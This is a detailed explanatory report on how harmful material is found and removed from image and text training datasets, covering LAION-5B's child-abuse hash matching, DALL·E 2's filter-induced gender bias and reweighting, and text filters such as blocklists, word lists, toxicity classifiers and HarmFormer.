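In a notice dated 19 December 2023, the day before the study's official publication date, LAION (2023) announced that it was taking its datasets offline for a safety review. It then obtained lists of fingerprints from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and Thiel. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a revised collection, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched these lists. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the British one 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, so some links must have matched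 more than one list.

LAION could do this without opening any of the links because it had already computed fingerprints of the pictures in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the picture behind a link. During the review, it also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

### What hash matching can and cannot find

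The fingerprints on these lists are called hashes. Child-protection organisations compute them from images their analysts have identified as abuse material, and share the hashes without the images.

A cryptographic hash, the kind LAION used, matches only exact copies of a file, so a picture that has been cropped or resized no longer matches. A perceptual hash captures what a picture looks like, so an altered copy still gets a similar hash. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft service that Thiel used, works this way. Perceptual matching finds more copies, but it can also wrongly match two different pictures. Neither kind of hash can identify an abuse image that nobody has put on a list.

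This limit matters for a disagreement about how much such material LAION-5B contained. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. The figure is an upper bound only for links that match the lists, and many of those links are probably dead. Altered copies and unlisted images could raise the total. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the study had found, but described this as a gut feeling. He attributed part of the difference to pictures that had gone offline. LAION's matching could detect those pictures if they were on a list and still online in early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, but it can't show how many altered or unlisted images there were.

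Finding images that are not on a hash list requires a classifier, but LAION warns that current filters are not reliable enough on their own. It recommends that people who build datasets from the web also get hash lists from expert organisations. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing a model's design and limits, for a classifier that detects child abuse images.

### Cleaning the old copies

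Many researchers had downloaded LAION-5B before its withdrawal. Publishing the removed links would help them clean their copies, but the list would also be a directory of child abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that even an ordinary update would create such a directory, because the sites that host datasets keep a public log of every change.

LAION solved this by removing many other links at the same time. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million of the original pairs, most of them because the picture had a very high score for sexual content and the caption contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version removes most sexual content and leaves out about 176 million pairs. The owner of an old copy deletes every pair missing from the new table. This removes the 2,236 links without revealing which they are, since they make up only about one in 29,000 of the pairs deleted using the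 less strict version.

Cleaning the table does not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and considered them more harmful than the dataset. A model can also produce new abuse images without having any in its training data, by combining what it has learned from other pictures. Some people have therefore proposed removing all pictures of children from training data. CISPA's 2026 study *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* found that this gives only limited protection.

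### Later checks on other collections

*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, a 2025 report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, found a problem similar to LAION-5B's in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures. Nearly 680 of them, or about one in a thousand, were known or suspected to be abusive images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. As with LAION's review, the search did not cover abuse material new to the centre. Researchers use NudeNet to train programs that detect nudity, so a tool for cleaning datasets can itself be trained on contaminated data. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the collection or a classifier trained on it.

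Amazon had the opposite problem, false positives. The company scans public web data for known abuse images before it trains its models. In 2025 it flagged 1,098,047 items, removed them and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In a letter to a US senator in April 2026, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of these items. The other 99.6 percent were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, had earlier written that all of Amazon's hundreds of thousands of reports concerned known abuse material.

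Amazon didn't explain the errors in its letter. Exact hashing almost never matches two different files, so the likely causes are overly loose perceptual matching or harmless files on the list. Losing a million harmless items does little damage to a large training set. The false reports were more serious because they went to an organisation that has to separate them from real cases.

Newer projects can build on earlier cleaning. *MONET* (2026) describes an open image collection built from a pool of about 121 million pictures. Its creators first removed 1.29 million LAION pictures that were not in the stricter version of Re-LAION. They then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers had flagged.

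Combining classifiers this way increases recall if the classifiers make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss one unsafe picture in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. The false positives also add up, which the MONET team accepted. As a last check, the team looked at the 100 pictures most similar to a few known unsafe ones and found nothing harmful. This is encouraging, but 100 pictures are a very small sample of the 118.6 million that remained.

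### How DALL·E 2's filter removed women

Filtering can also change who appears in a collection. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes this happening with DALL·E 2, a 2022 image generator. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, after using classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content.

For each category, OpenAI began with a definition and a few hundred examples of pictures that did or didn't fit it. It then improved the classifiers by active learning, using the current classifier to help choose which pictures people would label next. To find and correct false positives, OpenAI set the threshold low enough to flag almost every violent or sexual picture, along with many harmless ones. People labelled the flagged pictures, and OpenAI used the harmless ones to train the classifier not to flag similar pictures.

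This could not reveal harmful pictures that the classifier missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and tested each on the rest. It then searched the whole collection for pictures similar to the harmful ones that these versions tended to miss, and people labelled the matches.

OpenAI chose a low threshold for the final filter too, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filter removed about 5 percent of the collection, and most of those pictures didn't break OpenAI's content rules.

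To test the filter, OpenAI trained one copy of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, on the full collection and another on the filtered collection. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent content. But when OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI checked the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent but that of "man" by only 6 percent. It suggests two causes. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter removes more pictures of women. The classifier may also have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women more often.

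### Repairing the balance with weights

OpenAI did not put any pictures back. It reweighted the remaining ones, so that pictures of a kind that the filter had made rarer counted for more in training. The weight of a picture x is the ratio of its probability under the unfiltered data to its probability under the filtered data:

w(x) = p_unfiltered(x) / p_filtered(x)

Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 20 percent of the pictures of women and 5 percent of the pictures of men.

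| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Pictures after filtering | 400 (45.7%) | 475 (54.3%) |
| Weight | 50 / 45.7 = 1.09 | 50 / 54.3 = 0.92 |
| Effective number after weighting | 437.5 | 437.5 |

During training, the program multiplies each picture's contribution to the model's error by that picture's weight. A picture of a woman then affects the model's parameters slightly more than before and a picture of a man slightly less, so the two groups count equally again.

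In a real collection, nobody knows the probability of each picture, and most pictures have no label for gender. OpenAI estimated the ratio with another classifier. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections and trained the classifier to guess which collection a picture came from. If the classifier gives a picture an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the two samples are the same size, this ratio equals the one in the formula. OpenAI's method doesn't need the labels for gender, skin colour and age that Yang and colleagues had people add before balancing ImageNet's categories.

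OpenAI chose a simple classifier that recognises broad kinds of pictures but can't tell exactly which ones the filter would remove. Every picture in the filtered collection is also in the unfiltered one, so a classifier that had learned exactly what the filter removes would rate all the remaining pictures as equally typical of the filtered collection and give them all the same weight.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1 percent of their original values. Reweighting also reduced the change in frequency for most of the other words OpenAI checked, though OpenAI acknowledges that counting words in captions is only a rough test. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had found bias.

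Reweighting can't restore the pictures that the filter deleted. In the example, the 400 remaining pictures of women count as 437.5, but they are no more varied. If the filter has removed every picture of breastfeeding, none are left to reweight, so the model will learn nothing about breastfeeding from pictures.

Very large weights could also make a model copy some of its training pictures, even after near-copies are removed. Giving a picture a weight of 4 has much the same effect as showing it to the model four times, and OpenAI found that its models sometimes memorised pictures that had many near-copies in the collection. After OpenAI removed the near-copies, almost a quarter of the collection, a test with 50,000 prompts no longer produced any copied pictures.

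Reweighting also doesn't correct biases that existed before filtering. OpenAI tries to choose weights that reproduce the unfiltered collection, and the model trained on that collection already drew more men than women as chief executives.

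## How is harmful text removed from web-scale corpora?

Developers clean web text with a series of programs, usually starting with those that need the least computation. The least demanding program checks only a page's address, while the most demanding uses a large language model to read the whole page. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how much computation filtering requires. Applying the simple rules of an older corpus, C4, to 200 terabytes of raw files would take a machine with 192 virtual processors about five days. A language model that needed one second per page would take almost 32 years to read a billion pages one after another.

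### Blocklists of websites

Many pipelines use UT1, a blocklist of websites, to discard pages by their address. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools commonly use UT1 to control internet access, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023) used about 4.6 million entries from this list to build RefinedWeb, an English corpus of five trillion tokens. About 99 percent of the entries are adult sites, so in practice the list filters pornography. The hate and racism category has 390 entries, fewer than one in 10,000.

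When the team tried the list on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73 percent. The team then checked every domain with more than 4,000 matches and found fewer than 100 that were listed by mistake, including harmless blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. These domains accounted for a significant share of the removed text because each had thousands of pages, and the team took them off the list. Harmless domains with fewer matches probably stayed on it.

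Penedo and colleagues also searched page addresses for suspicious words. They removed a page if its address contained an unmistakable term such as "groupsex", even inside a longer word, while "porn" had to appear as a whole word. Milder words such as "sex" or "escort" counted only if the address contained at least two of them, which protected medical and legal pages. They did not search for "ass" inside longer words because that would have blocked addresses containing "Massachusetts".

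Other teams accept more false positives. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that combines UT1 with every site where more than a small share of pages contain banned expressions. The team preferred recall to precision and acknowledges that it blocked many harmless sites.

A blocklist can't catch a harmful page on an otherwise harmless site. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article encouraging self-harm, on how to vomit quickly and quietly, that appeared on a site which, judging by its name, is about soundproofing homes. Large platforms pose a similar problem, because blocking all of Reddit would remove far more harmless text than harmful. The Dolma dataset instead excludes 26,123 individual Reddit forums that were banned or contained a lot of adult material.

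Blocklists remain common because they take almost no compute to run. The *FLUX* pipeline (2026) still applies the UT1 blocklist before processing any text. In its tests, the list removed 0.26 percent of the tokens.

### Word lists

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the best-known example of filtering by word list. Google researchers built it from Common Crawl's April 2019 scan to train the language model T5. They deleted every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

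Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 with and without this step. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The deleted documents averaged 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest.

Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word by chance. Suppose such a word appears once every 10,000 words in ordinary prose. A 400-word page then has a 4 percent chance of containing one, while a 100,000-word novel is almost certain to. A single listed word could also get a forum thread on breast surgery removed from the corpus, even if nothing in it is offensive.

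Word lists target different kinds of harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied C4's list to sentences from Common Crawl that mention well-known people. The five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", though some matches for "dick" may have been people's names. Another list, derived from a hate speech database, most often matched words such as "slave" and "blacks", but also the harmless phrases "married to" and "of white". Both lists can miss a polite essay arguing that one race is inferior, because it need not contain any listed word.

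### Small classifiers trained on comments

A classifier can weigh all the words of a passage together, so a single swear word doesn't have to decide the result. Dolma used two classifiers trained with fastText, a program that learns how strongly words point to a category and is fast enough for billions of pages. The training examples came from the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, in which people tagged online comments as toxic, severely toxic, threatening, insulting, obscene or hateful towards a group.

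One classifier, for "hate", was trained to detect comments with any of these tags, unless "obscene" was the only one. The other, for "NSFW" (not safe for work), was trained to detect comments tagged "obscene". It detects obscene abuse but not sexual content in general, because its training examples were abusive comments rather than, for instance, erotic stories.

The pipeline scored every sentence and deleted those that scored above a threshold, leaving the rest of the page. This keeps much more text than C4's rule. It can also leave gaps, such as a reply without the insult it answers.

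The team compared two filtering thresholds by training small language models on the text each one left. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent. The models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests of language and knowledge, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left too little text.

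Removing hate is probably not the main reason for the better results. Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the classifier must have rated most of the sentences that only the stricter setting removed as harmless. The stricter setting may have worked mainly as a quality filter that removed informal or badly written text.

Developers can also use a ready-made classifier. Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Google used it for its Gopher and Gemini models. They ran Perspective, Dolma's hate classifier and profanity-check, a program that the creators of another corpus, the Pile, had used, on their own sentences. With a threshold of 0.8, Perspective flagged 459 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent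 of those.

Different thresholds can explain some of the gap in the totals, but two classifiers that detected the same thing should have agreed on more of the sentences. A developer who picks a toxicity classifier is therefore also picking a definition of toxicity. The classifiers were compared only with one another, so the results don't show which definition is closest to a careful reader's.

### Quality filters

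Quality filters remove far more text than harm filters. Some apply simple rules about length or repetition. Others keep text that resembles a reference collection, which usually includes Wikipedia, and can remove sensitive material even though they aren't designed to.

An early pipeline called CCNet measured this resemblance with a small language model for each language. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains, its creators trained the models on Wikipedia. Each model predicts a word from the four words before it. The measure, called perplexity, is high when the model predicts a page badly:

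perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | the four words before wᵢ))

N is the number of words on the page, and p is the probability the model gave to each word wᵢ, given the words before it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A pipeline can drop the pages with the highest perplexity. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a classifier to tell reference texts from ordinary web pages, and dropped pages that were too unlike the reference texts.

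Quality filters don't test whether a page is harmful. They may remove a teenager's post about self-harm because its slang and half-sentences don't read like an encyclopedia, yet keep a polished racist essay. The Dolma paper objects to the term "quality filter" because the criteria reflect an ideology about which text is worth keeping.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how much harmful text such filters remove. They trained one classifier to prefer text like Wikipedia and another to prefer text like OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones.

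Both filters removed some harmful sentences, but the harmful share of the remaining text rose by about 6 percent with the Wikipedia classifier and 26 percent with the OpenWebText classifier. The result may not hold for the whole web, because every test sentence mentioned someone with a Wikipedia page. Pornographic spam seldom mentions such people, and quality filters are more likely to remove it.

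Dolma also reports that its quality and toxicity filters mostly flagged different documents, so a developer can't substitute one for the other. Using both removed more text than the team had expected, so it could not use the stricter toxicity threshold without losing too much text.

### Labels written by a language model

Large language models can take context into account when classifying a page, but they are too slow and expensive to run on a whole corpus. Developers therefore use one to label a sample of pages and train a small classifier on those labels.

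To build Beam's quality classifier, Reflection had a language model label several hundred thousand pages as good or bad, trained a classifier on those labels, and tested it on a small set of hard cases. It measured performance as the chance that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. Reflection's classifier scored 0.91, while two widely used quality classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, scored 0.65 and 0.52. A fastText classifier trained on the same labels scored only 0.75, so good labels alone were not enough to reach 0.91.

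Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft used the same method to detect harm. They argue that existing tools confuse harmful pages with pages about harm. Their scheme covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, they label a page safe, topical or toxic. Topical pages discuss the subject without promoting it, while toxic pages promote it or give instructions. For example, an IBM introduction to ethical hacking is topical, and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. A developer can then delete the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

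To create a test set, the team drew a million random pages from Common Crawl and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to pick out the roughly 50,000 that were even remotely related to the five harms. The team then chose a varied set of 491 pages, including some unrelated ones. Two in-house experts labelled each page independently, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

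The team then wrote a more detailed prompt that told GPT-4o how to assign the labels. Its toxic labels had a precision of 87 percent and a recall of 79 percent on the experts' pages. Perspective API, which had to score the pages in pieces of 500 characters, reached 80 and 51 percent. The comparison favours GPT-4o, because the team refined the prompt to do well on this test set, and Perspective was not built to detect disinformation or drug sales. The prompt worked much less well with other models. Recall fell to 55 percent with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 3 percent with a version of DeepSeek's R1.

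Given the prompt, GPT-4o labeled three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer web corpus. The team then trained a classifier, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of these pages, leaving out most of the safe ones. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters, reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page, and labels each kind of harm separately. The table shows how well GPT-4o's toxic labels matched the experts', and how well HarmFormer's matched GPT-4o's.

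| Harm | Toxic pages in the expert set | GPT-4o against experts (precision / recall) | HarmFormer against GPT-4o (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 73% / 61% | 59% / 44% |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 80% / 57% | 64% / 57% |
| Sexual content | 41 | 89% / 87% | 92% / 88% |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 77% / 77% | 77% / 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 59% / 83% | 88% / 88% |
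| Any toxic label | – | 87% / 79% | 88% / 81% |

HarmFormer's overall F1 score of 0.85 measures how closely it matches GPT-4o's labels, including the wrong ones. For hate and violence, HarmFormer's errors add to GPT-4o's. If HarmFormer finds 44 percent of the hateful pages that GPT-4o recognises and none of those GPT-4o misses, it finds only about 27 percent of the pages the experts would call hateful. The figures for self-inflicted harm are also uncertain because the expert set has only 12 toxic pages in that category, so detecting one page more or less changes GPT-4o's recall by 8 points.

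Many false positives were news reports of hateful statements or violent acts, which both GPT-4o and HarmFormer tended to misclassify as promoting hate or violence. The distinction between topical and toxic text was meant to prevent this error.

HarmFormer did less well on OpenAI's public set of 1,680 short texts for testing content filters. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o with the team's prompt and 0.66 for Perspective. Web pages are longer than these texts, so the result doesn't directly measure how HarmFormer would do on a web corpus, but it tests the classifier on labels that GPT-4o didn't write.

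### How much harmful text the corpora contain

Mendu and colleagues also used GPT-4o's labels to estimate how common harmful pages are. A page can count towards several harms, so the columns add up to slightly more than the totals.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
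| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Toxic, total** | **4.1%** | **2.1%** | **3.9%** |
| **Topical, total** | **3.4%** | **6.8%** | **10.6%** |

Toxic sexual content is about a quarter as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, which is consistent with C4's use of a word list made up largely of sexual terms. Toxic pages about illegal activities are almost as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, and hateful and ideological ones are more common. The three samples don't come from the same pages, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that C4's filters removed little toxic content other than pornography.

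Topical pages make up a larger share of the filtered corpora. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to the quality filters, which discard many shopping pages and so leave a higher proportion of news, health and legal pages. The same shift may explain why FineWeb has the most toxic pages on self-inflicted harm. Across the three corpora, 91 percent of the toxic pages in this category concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, subjects that a well-written health article can also handle badly.

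The team has not yet trained a model on text filtered with HarmFormer, and all its data is in English.

### The arithmetic of rare content

When harmful documents are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose 0.1 percent of a billion documents are harmful, and a filter catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 900,000 harmful documents and 9.99 million harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged documents are harmful.

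A developer can run a second check that uses more compute on only the flagged documents. For example, this check might confirm 95 percent of the harmful documents and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 900,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.3% |
| Confirmed by the check | 855,000 | 499,500 | 63.1% |

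The second check runs on only 10.9 million documents, about one in 92, so it can use 92 times as much compute per document as a program that reads everything, without using more in total. It returns almost 9.5 million harmless documents to the corpus, along with 45,000 harmful ones. Together, the two steps catch 85.5 percent of the harmful documents.

The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of harmful documents for each harmless one. Each step multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false-positive rate:

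1/999 × 0.90/0.01 × 0.95/0.05 ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to 63.1 percent.

This works only if the two steps make independent mistakes. If both misclassify news reports about hate crimes, the second check will confirm many of the first filter's errors. Suppose it wrongly confirms half of the harmless documents it checks instead of 5 percent. Then 5 million harmless documents remain flagged, and only 15 percent of the flagged documents are harmful. A pair like HarmFormer and GPT-4o runs this risk because HarmFormer was trained on GPT-4o's labels and both have trouble with news reports.

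Because harmful pages are rare, shares like those Mendu and colleagues report are also hard to estimate. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled 1 percent of harmless pages as toxic, these mistakes would account for nearly a quarter of the 4.1 percent it found in Common Crawl. It found hate and violence in 0.2 percent, and one mistake in every thousand harmless pages would account for about half of that. The expert set can't be used to measure how often this happens, because the team chose most of its pages for their harmful subject matter.

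*CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for post-training data that includes a two-stage filter. It first scores each text with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. By default, it accepts texts that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5, and can send the rest to a large language model. This takes less computation than sending every flagged text to the language model, but it doesn't correct Detoxify's mistakes on texts that score below 0.1 or above 0.5. For example, a court report that scored 0.78 because it quoted a racist threat would be rejected without a second check. For clinical, legal and social science texts, *CuratorKIT* suggests accepting everything below 0.2. This reduces the number of texts that need a second check, but those above 0.5 are still rejected.

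### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports to find out how developers filter harmful text. Besides the methods above, they found projects that relied on people. For the BLOOM model, for example, volunteers drew up a list of websites to include, which avoids having to block the rest. The reports became more open for a time after a prominent 2021 critique of large language models, then vaguer again. In its report on the Gemma model, Google mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful content but doesn't identify them. For Gemini, it refers to its own safety policies.

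The survey lists ten models whose reports don't mention filtering, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. It also lists GPT-4, apparently by mistake, since *Dolma* says OpenAI reported using word lists and classifiers to remove erotic and other prohibited material from GPT-4's pretraining data. *Dolma* also says that Google used Perspective API on PaLM 2's training text, but didn't report the threshold or whether it scored sentences or whole pages. It adds that Meta appears not to have filtered Llama 2's text for toxicity, and to have left the problem to later training.

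Reports from 2026 vary just as much in detail. *FLUX* lists its filters in order and gives the number of documents and tokens that the blocklist removed. Reflection reports how many tokens Beam lost at each quality step, to the nearest billion, but gives no such figures for its harm filters.

Without published removal rates, outsiders can't tell whether a harm filter removed a thousandth of the text or a fifth. They know what C4 lost to its word list only because Dodge and colleagues published the text it removed.

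## Do the methods used for image datasets work for web-scale text?

Classifiers, human review of doubtful cases and reweighting work for text much as they do for images. Hash matching works on text only for exact copies. ImageNet's first step, in which people judged every category, isn't possible because web pages don't come with categories. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that ImageNet's creators collected pictures according to an explicit hierarchy of concepts, while a web corpus contains whatever pages passed certain rules.

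### The cost of reading everything

ImageNet's twelve students had only 2,832 category names to judge. At ten seconds each, one person could get through that list in eight hours. Without such a list, reviewers would have to judge the documents themselves. The corpus that Held (2026) describes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* started with 18.71 billion of them. At ten seconds each, and with 2,000 hours in a working year, the calculation is:

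18.71 billion × 10 seconds ≈ 52 million hours ≈ 26,000 working years

At ten seconds per document, twelve people would need more than 2,100 years to review the dataset. But the average document has about 1,350 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words, and takes about four minutes to read. At that speed, the review would take more than 600,000 person-years.

Reviewing websites instead of pages would be faster, but would still take too long. In a sample of Common Crawl with 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each. At a minute per site, one person could judge them in about eight weeks. The sample also contained 14.7 million smaller sites, which would take the same person over 120 years. The verdicts would also share a weakness with blocklists, because they would apply to whole sites and not individual pages.

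### Matching known text

Datakit, the pipeline that Held describes, uses a method that closely resembles hash matching. It prepares training data for Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Datakit deletes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, a standard test for models, so that a model can't do well by memorising the answers. This step removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the corpus.

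A developer could run the same search with a list of known harmful texts, such as terrorist manifestos or bomb-making manuals. It would find complete copies and long excerpts but miss paraphrases and translations. Changing every thirteenth word of a 1,000-word manual, 76 words in all, would leave no 13-word run for the search to match. Looser methods for finding near-duplicates tolerate a few changed words, but not a complete rewording.

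Searching for copies of known material misses altered versions, which matters more for text than for images of child abuse. An abuse image is illegal in itself, so a list of known files is useful even if it is incomplete. A bomb-making manual is dangerous because of the information it contains, and a reworded copy is just as dangerous. The search can also flag harmless text, such as a newspaper article that quotes a long sentence from a listed manifesto in order to condemn it.

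### Used, quoted or discussed

ImageNet's team also removed labels that a photograph can't show, such as "philanthropist". Text doesn't have this problem, because a page can state that someone is a philanthropist. The closest problem for text is telling whether a passage uses an offensive word, quotes it or discusses it. ImageNet's students could judge each label by its definition, but on a web page the surrounding text matters too. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people rated swear words with and without a short dialogue around them, and the dialogue strongly affected how offensive the words seemed.

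Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this distinction on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false statements. In one pair, a statement claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats the claim to trace it to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest phrase that a statement and its reply shared averaged 3.4 words, and a filter that searches for such phrases will flag both.

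The team gave several systems hateful statements and expert-written replies, and asked which were hate speech.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The test was small, so most of these figures could be off by six to nine points. But the errors seem to come from confusing mention with use. With hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5 percent of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and probably do better, but the small classifiers that filter whole corpora may perform more like the older systems in the table.

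It is less clear how often the problem arises. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), researchers deleted the quotations from counterspeech replies and replaced common slurs with the word "person". The replies' toxicity scores hardly changed, so mentions of hate speech were probably too rare to explain why counterspeech scored as toxic. But court records, history lessons and news reports, which HarmFormer often misjudged, quote hateful language more routinely than these replies in online discussions do.

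Commercial filters make similar mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they often relied on words for groups, such as "black". The services flagged too much counterspeech and missed hate expressed without such words.

The distinction between use and mention doesn't help with reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. These speakers are using the word, so a filter would need information about who is speaking. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to label posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement was only 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur.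 Telling them to assume that the author belonged to the group barely improved agreement. They were all recruited through networks for AI researchers, and a broader sample might have disagreed even more.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same 300 posts to eight language models, mostly from 2024. Four of these were built for moderation. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two models beat that, and only after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt. The models performed poorly, but the labels they were scored against were also unreliable, because they came from a majority vote among people who often disagreed.

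### Author, subject and dialect

To balance ImageNet's pictures, workers recorded the gender, skin colour and age of the people in them. With text, it isn't obvious whom to count. Suppose a white British man writes a biography of the novelist Zora Neale Hurston in standard English and quotes her characters' Black Southern dialect. A developer who wants more text about Black women would repeat this book in the training data, but one who wants more text by Black authors would not. A developer interested in dialect might want only the quotations.

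Authors are the hardest to count because many web pages don't name one, and a name is weak evidence of someone's gender or race. The people a text describes are easier to count. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* searched 102,727 web documents for words describing gender or nationality and for people's names, then looked up the names in Wikidata, an open database, to find each person's gender and country of birth. Even so, only ten of seventeen world regions appeared in at least 50 sentences. Counting mentions also ignores what a sentence says about someone. A page of insults against women counts as text about women, so a developer who increased the share of text about women could end up adding abuse.

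Automatic labelling introduces bias. Yang and colleagues tried using face detectors to find people in ImageNet's pictures, but decided against it because a detector may recognise some groups better than others. They had workers identify the people instead. Workers can't label billions of documents by hand, so a text developer has to either accept the labelling program's bias or measure it on a sample and correct for it.

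Reweighting can work without these labels if the goal is only to undo a shift that a filter caused. OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's training images this way, and the same method should work for documents, though it would only restore the web's original balance.

### Human review of hard cases

People can review the documents that are hard to classify automatically, even though they can't read a whole corpus. One document in a million from Marin's corpus is 18,710 documents, which one person could read in about eight months at four minutes each. OpenAI divided the work between classifiers and people in this way for DALL·E 2.

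Disagreement between filters is one way to find hard cases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's input and output) on the same sentences, then selected 500 for human review, deliberately including many on which the systems disagreed. Two linguistics students judged each sentence, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They gave the same answer 85 percent of the time and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters had flagged.

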